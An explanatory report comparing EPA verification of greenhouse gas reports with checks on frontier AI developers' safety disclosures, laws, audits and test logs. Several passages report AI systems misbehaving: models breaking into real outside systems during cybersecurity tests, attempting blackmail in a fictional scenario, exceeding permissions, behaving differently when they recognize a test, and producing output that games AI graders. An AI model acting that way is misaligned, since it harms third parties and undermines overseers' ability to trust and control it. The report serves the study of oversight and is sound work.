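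In 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group whose scientists also worked on the Alvarez and ammonia studies, flew over 12 basins that produce about 70 percent of US onshore oil and gas. EDF first reported that emissions were more than four times EPA's inventory estimate, then raised this to about five times after the full analysis.

The measured loss rate, 1.6 percent of production, was lower than the rate behind the 63 percent gap for 2015. The multiple is larger mainly because the EPA estimate for these basins was so low. The two results also differ in scope, since Alvarez and colleagues included pipelines and storage across the country.

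EDF then launched its own satellite, MethaneSAT, which worked for just over a year before the group lost contact with it. The first assessment of its data, published in February 2026, covers 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026) reports that emissions averaged 50 percent above official estimates such as EPA's inventory. That figure is a global average of comparisons with government inventories, so it can't be used to judge American companies' GHGRP reports.

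If equipment failures explain most of the gap between reported and measured emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program's old method of counting valves would have missed them too. The EPA tried to fix this in its 2024 revision of Subpart W.

### Carbon dioxide from burning fuel

A good fuel record gives an accurate figure for carbon dioxide emissions but almost no information about methane emissions. If a gas engine burns 99.5 percent of its fuel and the rest escapes, a calculation that assumes complete burning overstates the carbon dioxide by only half a percent. But the escaped fuel accounts for all of the engine's methane emissions, and the loss is too small for even an accurate meter to detect.

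In *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (2008), Ackerman and Sundquist compared two sets of figures for 2004 emissions. The Department of Energy had calculated one from fuel use, and the other came from an EPA database that relied largely on stack monitors. The national totals differed by 3.5 percent, but the average difference at individual plants was about 17 percent, partly because the two agencies treated some plants differently, such as those that also sell heat.

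The data are older than the GHGRP, and the comparison can't show which figure was right for any one plant. But fuel records and stack monitors have different sources of error, so the close match between their totals is good evidence that neither is far off. Most sites have no comparable pair of records for methane.

### Snapshots and a disputed instrument

Companies can reasonably object that a measurement taken on one afternoon doesn't represent a year. At the Charlotte Motor Speedway landfill in North Carolina, the annual satellite average is about 29,000 tons. Earlier snapshots, expressed as annual rates, gave averages of 20,000, 25,000 and 103,000 tons. The highest average came from satellite images in which researchers could see a plume, so it left out days when emissions were too low to detect.

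The objection is strongest for a single site. Across 250 landfills, errors from badly timed flights should largely cancel out, because some flights will catch an unusual release and others will miss one. Cusworth and colleagues found a smaller gap at the 20 landfills they flew over ten or more times, where measured emissions were 1.4 times the reported amount. That might mean sparse flights exaggerated the overall gap, or only that those 20 landfills had better reports.

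Timing could still bias every measurement in the same direction if sites emit more during the day, when aircraft fly. Alvarez and colleagues considered this for oil and gas and thought it unlikely to explain the difference between reported and measured emissions. Balasus and colleagues had 95 to 129 usable days of satellite data a year at each landfill, so the days they sampled were probably representative, but the satellite always passes in the early afternoon. Continuous monitoring from a tower avoids both problems, and researchers in New Jersey have used a tower to monitor a landfill for two and a half years.

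Instruments can also fail. In 2013 and 2014, EDF and the University of Texas at Austin published two studies of methane from gas production sites. They took some measurements with the Hi Flow Sampler, a portable device that draws in a whole leak and measures it. Touché Howard, the engineer who developed an early version of the technology, argued that the sampler's sensors could malfunction and make large leaks look small. In 2016 someone complained to EPA's inspector general that the studies were flawed and that EPA had relied on them.

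The EPA Office of Inspector General found evidence that some samplers had failed under certain conditions. EPA researchers had seen such failures in 2011 while measuring storage tanks, where the gas contained a lot of hydrocarbons other than methane. The researcher who oversaw the Texas measurements agreed that the sampler could fail, but thought it happened less often than Howard claimed. David Allen, who led the studies, said he had seen no evidence of the failures Howard described. Only a few samplers had been field-tested, and the results were inconclusive, so the inspector general could not say how common the problem was.

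EPA had not used the studies' data in its inventory or its GHGRP rules, but the GHGRP did allow companies to use such samplers for some equipment at processing plants and pipelines. The inspector general considered this acceptable because nobody had shown that the device failed on the nearly pure methane found there. The inspector general added that some uncertainty was acceptable in the GHGRP data because EPA doesn't use the program to check compliance with an emission limit.

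The alleged sampler fault would have made measurements too low, so the dispute doesn't support the claim that measurements exaggerate emissions. The fault also doesn't fully explain the low inventory. Alvarez and colleagues note that a faulty sampler couldn't account for production emissions more than twice EPA's estimate.

### Poor methods or false reports

Most of the gap between reported and measured emissions seems to come from EPA's methods. At the ammonia plants, the equations left out leaks, so even plants that reported honestly had to report far too little. For oil and gas, the main comparisons are with EPA's own inventory and provide little evidence about any company's honesty.

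Landfills are a harder case because companies can choose which of two methods' results to report. For every ton that the four southeastern landfills reported, the satellite data showed about six, and the generation-first method would have given about four. About three of the five missing tons were therefore due to the choice of method, and the other two were emissions that neither method captured. A company may legally report the lower result if it believes that result is the better one. Some companies probably chose it because it was lower, but emissions measurements can't be used to determine what their managers believed.

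These measurements are also a poor way to detect ordinary lies. The researchers didn't inspect gas meters or maintenance logs. A landfill that exaggerated the area under its final cap to claim a higher collection efficiency would look the same from the air as one whose wells had flooded. Even with a year of satellite data, the error ranges for the four landfills were 7 to 14 percent. Measurements with that much error could easily miss a false entry like the boiler manager's, which is only 8 percent too low.

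## What frontier AI developers disclose and who checks it

Frontier AI developers' safety disclosures are mostly prose, unlike greenhouse gas reports, which are mostly numbers calculated with prescribed equations. No government prescribes the tests behind the numbers that the AI disclosures do contain.

Developers produce three main kinds of document. A safety framework explains in general terms how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and what precautions it takes. A model report, often called a system card, describes the tests, risks and safeguards of one model. An incident report tells a government agency, usually in confidence, that something has gone wrong. Companies published frameworks and model reports voluntarily for several years before any state required them.

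### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

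A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the framework mainly covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models, protects its systems from intruders and makes sure its staff follow the framework. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

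Each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, so two developers can assess the same risk differently and both comply. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which makes specific commitments legally riskier than vague ones.

Every frontier developer must publish a model report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers' reports need little more than a product description with languages, intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that an existing system card meets the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

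A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, for example if it helps with the company's own research. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

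### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

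New York requires a model report similar to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the basic items, which, as in California, include release date, languages and intended uses.

New York differs more in who receives the information. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Government Technology reports that the office will also assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The office hasn't yet had the chance to use its rulemaking power, but if it standardizes what developers submit, the developers' reports could become easier to compare.

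### Which incidents developers must report

Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident." New York will allow 72 hours. The public can also report incidents to California, which will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, according to DLA Piper (2025).

Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. California's legislators limited some categories to events that cause harm. New York's definition, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, includes loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An earlier version of New York's act, summarized by Jones Walker, also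 counted unauthorized use of a model and critical failures of technical controls.

Four incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how much California's definition of a critical safety incident matters. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to publish. If nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company, the break-ins probably didn't meet California's definition.

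### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. New York's final law also prohibits false or misleading statements.

Suppose a company reports that its filters block 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, but an engineer copied that figure from an older model's report, and the true figure for the new model is 80 percent. The company believed the figure, so it acted in good faith. But if a simple check would have caught the mistake, publishing the figure was arguably unreasonable, and the company could be liable in California. Now suppose the 99 percent is correct, but the test used only crude requests that any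 filter would catch. The statement is true, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it was misleading.

California's ban isn't limited to official reports, so it could apply to interviews and blog posts. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is plausible for optional remarks, since companies face no penalty for silence and their lawyers tend to be cautious. The concern applies less to model reports, because large developers have to publish their risk assessments.

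### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had passed by early December 2026. The most detailed text is the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its disclosure rules resemble California's, but it would also require:

- model reports with summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims";
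- an unredacted copy, sent to the regulator, of any publication from which the developer has removed information;
- a yearly outside audit of whether each large developer followed its own framework;
- a report on a critical safety incident within 72 hours, including a loss of control that injured nobody.

The July bill's rule on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only model reports, and only statements the company knows to be inaccurate or to give a false impression. The company that mistakenly copied the 99 percent figure from an old report would not have broken it. But the bill's maximum penalty is higher, at $1 million for each day a violation continues.

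The compliance auditor could not hold a financial stake in the developer or charge a fee that depended on its findings. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

An audit of compliance can't show whether the framework is any good. A company could promise to run one easy test, run it, and pass. The July bill therefore adds a second check for the biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time.

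A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict with the company that pays it. But protection counts as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

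*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill gave the regulator no budget authorization or hiring authority. The bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on the same subjects. Trahan has since released a revised version without that restriction on stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised bill with its two rivals:

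| Bill | Who would test or verify | Main power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

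Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would require frameworks and incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in checking what companies disclose, because government staff would test models themselves, including before a company uses a model internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticize its timing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which several generations of models could appear.

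### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the Trump administration to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. The deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with the president in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. A company that misses either date breaks a public promise, but the accord is not a law.

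### Statements in a real model report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. It predates California's SB 53 but contains most of what the law now requires. Its claims fall into four types, some much easier to disprove than others.

| Type of statement | Example from the system card | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
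| Test score | In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs | Transcripts of the runs, or a repeat of the test on the same version |
| Description of procedure | Anthropic's web crawler doesn't enter password-protected pages | Crawler logs, website owners' records, or an employee |
| Judgment of risk | The worrying behavior Anthropic found isn't a major new risk | Almost nothing, though internal messages could show that the company didn't believe it |
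| Promise | Anthropic will regularly test its frontier models before and after release | A long period without tests, although the card sets no schedule |

Test scores are the easiest to check, but some are less precise than they look. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon by giving volunteers up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). An outsider with the graders' records could confirm the averages without learning much about the true ratio.

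A correct score can also mislead if the model behaves differently outside the test, for instance because it recognizes the test. Repeating the test would produce the same reassuring score.

A developer's description of its procedures is often a simple matter of fact, but the evidence is usually inside the company. Some procedures involve a second party that could contradict a false report. For example, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it.

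Readers most want to know the company's judgment of risk, which is also the hardest part of a disclosure to disprove. If a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and none happens, the true chance could still have been 20 percent. A regulator can check whether the cited tests took place and whether the company left out unfavorable results, but it has no known correct figure to compare with the company's estimate.

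A promise can be checked if it includes a date or a number. "Regular testing" could mean weekly or yearly, but if a developer promises to publish results within 30 days of release, anyone can tell whether it met the deadline.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies have recently given outsiders much more access to the evidence behind their statements. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

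In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its document *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

The limits on these assessors could matter a great deal. An agreed scope may exclude the part of the company where the problem is. Even a short delay could hold back a critical finding until after the model it concerns is released. Readers of the published version couldn't tell whether a redaction protects a real secret or removes the one figure that contradicts the company's claims. It is too early to know how either company will use these powers.

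Staff with employee-like access can still check things that no reader of a model report can, such as whether a company ran a test five times and published only the best result. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may also notice when they describe similar evidence differently. But the companies invited METR in, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that Congress should require them at every company.

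### How complete the disclosures are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items of information about their models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some of the items and companies between the two years, which may explain part of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company gets credit for disclosing an item whether or not the information is true.

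*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) compared 16 companies' public behavior with the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company could have excellent security and still score zero if it published nothing about it.

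The clearest failures are late or missing model reports, which anyone can spot by comparing a model's release date with its report's publication date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment it made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

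xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to look at. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released that April, on the ground that it wasn't a frontier model.

Google's and OpenAI's defenses both depended on how they defined a release. If a company can decide that a release is "experimental" or "not frontier," it can also decide when it owes a report. SB 53 partly limits this discretion. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and requires the report by the time of release. But companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models the law covers.

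### How accurate they are

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards against a misaligned model at that level and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

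The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what its framework meant, so better records wouldn't settle this kind of dispute. A company that writes its own rules can write them loosely, and the good-faith exception probably protects a company that follows a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence.

Outsiders can sometimes check a reported score directly. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When the company released o3 in April 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which had created the test, measured its score at about 10 percent.

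Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time, used better supporting software, or tested it on a different selection of problems. It did not accuse OpenAI of inventing the result. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Both scores could be correct, for different versions of o3 under different conditions. But a customer who relied on the December figure would have expected a model more than twice as good at these problems as the one they could use.

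## Which checking techniques work for AI safety disclosures

EPA's checks rely on thousands of plants calculating similar quantities by similar methods. There are perhaps ten frontier AI developers, and each designs its own tests. Some of EPA's techniques fail under those conditions, while others, such as site audits, become far more practical.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from product testing, aviation, penetration testing and finance. *Position* (2026), a paper on the carbon footprint of open-source AI, draws instead on studies of corporate environmental reporting, which found that voluntary disclosures are often incomplete and biased in the company's favor. It argues that imperfect figures are still useful because they show orders of magnitude and trends. That may be true of carbon, but when a company's decision to release a model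 depends on a safety test, a few percentage points matter. The case for or against applying each EPA technique to safety disclosures rests mainly on analogy.

### A hypothetical test report

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. The model attacks each of 100 simulated networks five times. Under the developer's safety framework, a model that succeeds in at least 20 percent of attempts needs extra safeguards before release. The model report lists 90 successes in 500 attempts, or 18 percent, up from 12 percent for the previous model. The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

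The report leaves out two facts. The developer ran the whole test five times, and the other four runs gave results between 20 and 23 percent. The test software also erased the model's notes after every step. With its notes, the model would have succeeded in 34 percent of attempts.

Picking the lowest of five runs makes passing much more likely. If the model's true success rate on this setup is 21 percent and the runs' attempts are independent, a single run has about a 27 percent chance of scoring below 20 percent. With five runs, the chance that at least one scores below 20 percent is about 80 percent (1 − 0.73⁵). An engineer could do this without meaning to cheat, by blaming each high result on a bug and rerunning the test until the result looked right.

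### The method behind a score

A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the goal. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

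ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups as used with the version of Astra released in September. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. On the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long histories. The September version scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one.

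To interpret a score, readers need to know how much effort the model put into reasoning as well as which setup was used. Users can choose the effort level, and on the standard setup the September version scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on that choice.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the setups in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the standard one. OpenAI blamed the low score on the missing features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a test always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both arguments are sound, because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions and the adapted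 one estimates what a customer could get from this model. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

Scores mislead readers when a table omits the test setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September in the same column, without naming the setup. A reader would see a gain of 92 points in two months, but the gain on the standard setup was 55 points.

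OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had good reason to find the setup that brought out the model's full ability. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient for the developer, who has little reason to look for a setup that raises it. On the hacking test, the model scored 18 percent instead of 34 when the setup erased its notes. Most landfill operators likewise chose the method that generally gave lower emissions figures.

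Requiring two results for each dangerous-capability test would address this better than prescribing a single standard setup, which might be too weak, like EPA's default methane factor for gas engines. One result would come from a common setup, for comparing developers, and the other from the developer's strongest setup, for judging the danger. The report would also have to state the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and the result of every run. Brundage and colleagues note that public reports often omit such details, which makes independent verification nearly impossible.

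ARC Prize already does much of this. It publishes its testing code and replays of each ARC-AGI-3 run, keeps some of its tasks private, and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about testing it. Its policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, yet every GPT-6 Astra run had a published cost above $17,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an exception for important models. Outsiders can ask about the discrepancy only because the foundation publishes both the rule and the costs.

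### How quickly tests go out of date

A test that a regulator prescribes may be useless by the time the rule takes effect. When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored as high as 1 percent. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, a model had scored 100 percent.

EPA took more than four years, from July 2010 to October 2014, to settle how companies should handle their confidential inputs. In 2022, Congress ordered new methods for measuring oil and gas emissions, and no company has yet had to file a report that uses them. EPA can take years to write rules about burning gas because a cubic foot of it will produce the same amount of carbon dioxide in 2040 as it does today. An agency that started writing ARC-AGI-3 into a regulation in March 2026 and took four years would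 finish in 2030, but within eight months the test no longer distinguished the best models from one another on the adapted setup.

This is a good argument against putting particular tests in a statute or a slow regulation, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to state their methods, since the list of things to state (version, setup, effort, attempts, runs) would hardly change from one test to the next. A smaller body could then update the tests. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year, partly because tasks can leak. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes repeated cycles of standard-setting, with private verifiers contributing what they learn to the next cycle.

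The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a federal law would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to put in place. If Congress overrode state AI laws before the methods and assessors were ready, there could be a period with no working rules.

An outdated test of dangerous capabilities can also err on the side of caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous model scored 78.5 percent. ExploitBench can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous than Astra, but a developer can't cite a perfect score as evidence that a model is safe. The developer has to find a harder test, such as ExploitGym, where Astra scored 42.4 percent.

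OpenAI also acknowledged a concern that Astra's exposure to old software flaws might have affected the results. If a model has already been exposed to the answers, its score overstates the danger. An outdated test setup is worse because it can make a capable model look harmless.

### Automatic checks with only ten reporters

Most of the checks in EPA's *Report Verification* would work on the hacking report with little change if the developer submitted standard fields as well as prose. A stopper check could block the report until the developer entered the setup and the number of runs. A range check would catch a success rate of 180 percent. If an engineer typed 13 percent instead of 18, a program could divide 90 by 500 and find the mistake, but only if the form asked for the counts.

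The program could also calculate the margin of error. For 90 successes in 500 independent attempts, or 18 percent, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be above the 20 percent limit. The program could flag any result that close to a limit, which would prompt a reviewer to ask for the results of other runs. The developer would then have to disclose the four higher results or lie about them.

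A completed disclosure form can still be uninformative if, for example, its "safeguards" field accepts the answer "industry-standard measures." *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites research arguing that disclosure requirements can be cheap and feasible to adopt without protecting anyone.

Comparing a report with the previous one is useful if both used the same method. The rise from 12 to 18 percent would look normal for a newer model. A fall would be worth asking about, especially if the model had become better at ordinary programming.

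OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contains a figure that such a check would flag. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The drop may be a real improvement, but a reviewer would want to know whether Astra also ran without safeguards, which OpenAI's sentence leaves unclear, and how many attempts the 0 percent covers. The true rate could still be about 3 percent if there were 100 attempts, or about 0.3 percent if there were 1,000.

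A program should also save every version of a report. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that some of OpenAI's published scores changed around the launch. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell from 83 percent to 80.5, then returned to 83. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6 percent in a draft for the press and 99.99 percent on the live page. OpenAI said that adjustments between draft and final versions are normal. The ARC-AGI-3 change may reflect a different effort setting, since ARC Prize measured 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at "high" on the adapted setup. A rule could require a short reason for each change so that readers wouldn't have to guess.

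EPA's statistical checks, by contrast, would be nearly useless. Suppose a program flags any developer whose figure is more than three standard deviations from the average. An extreme figure also increases the standard deviation, so there is a limit to how far one reporter among *n* can be from the average:

largest possible distance = (n − 1) / √n standard deviations

With ten developers, no figure can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean. That is below the program's cutoff, so it could never flag anyone. A lower cutoff could flag outliers, but the developers use different tests, and the developer that stands out might simply have the most capable model.

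Checking first digits against Benford's law doesn't work either, because percentages usually don't span a wide enough range. Even with suitable numbers, ten reports would be too few. About three of the ten numbers should begin with 1, but anywhere from one to six would be unremarkable.

The program could find some missing reports by comparing submissions with companies' release announcements. That wouldn't reveal models that companies use only internally, and California has no register of the developers its law covers.

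### Auditing every developer

Audits would be easier for AI safety disclosures because there are few developers. The 100 visits a year in Grogan-McCulloch's example would reach few greenhouse gas reporters, but they would allow ten visits to each of ten AI developers, so a regulator wouldn't need software to decide whom to visit. EPA spends $9.9 million a year on its whole greenhouse gas program, and the same budget would provide nearly $1 million per developer.

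An auditor with access to the hacking test's records could find the other four runs in an afternoon, but could not discover them by sending questions to the model through its public interface. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators were mostly limited to such questioning, often for a few weeks or even days before a release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent agreements with embedded assessors provide more access, but the companies still decide how much.

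People with the right skills are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Government agencies also have trouble matching private salaries, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public supervision.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first matches the best current practice, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now. Financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, despite having had much more practice than AI auditors. AI auditors would therefore probably catch an engineer who reran a test until the model passed and left the failed results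 on a server, but they might well miss a company that deleted those results.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters as much as access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favors having a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or paying them from a central fund, and suggests an oversight board to monitor their work. Random assignment and central payment were two of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. ARI proposes a compromise in which developers choose accredited verifiers but must also accept government-assigned audits.

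Random assignment of auditors would be less effective than it was in Gujarat, because there are so few AI developers that the same handful of auditors would keep returning to the same companies. Audits would have to rely more on secure funding and repeat checks of the auditors' work.

### Checking test logs without keeping them

The evidence for the 18 percent figure is the test log, which contains every instruction, every action the model took and the grade for each attempt. The developer has a good reason not to publish the log or give it to an agency that might leak it, because others could use its record of successful attacks to attack networks. A tool like EPA's inputs verification tool, which checks confidential figures and then discards them, could work for test logs.

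The developer would upload the 500 records to a government server. Software would confirm that none was missing, count the successes, check that the model version matched the one in the report, and recalculate the percentage. It would send the agency a summary and delete the rest. If the records contained 110 successes instead of the reported 90, the summary would show the discrepancy without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

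The grades are easy to count but much harder to check, because someone has to read a long record and judge whether the model really broke in. EPA's tool, by comparison, only has to multiply the inputs. Human inspectors could check a random sample of the records on the developer's premises, and an AI system could read all the records.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes AI screening of this kind to enforce an agreement that bans some kinds of AI research. The system would read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and could pass on only its findings about compliance. The paper warns that inspectors would have to verify that the screening took place every time, and that the AI was competent, hard to manipulate and not sabotaging the work. Manipulation is already a practical concern. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing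 what an AI grader will rate highly. Such a model might also be able to fool the system that checks the grades.

The tool would have the same weakness as EPA's, because a developer could upload only the best of five runs. An agency could reduce this risk by making developers register each run before it starts and submit a cryptographic hash of the log when it ends. The agency could then see when a developer had registered five runs but published only one, and it could use the hash to detect any later change to the log.

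A developer could still run a test without registering it. The agency would need someone else's records to detect this, much as a gas supplier's bill can reveal a false fuel figure. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider has records of their use. But one test is a tiny part of a developer's computing, so only itemized records would help. If the developer owns its data centers, no cloud provider has records to check.

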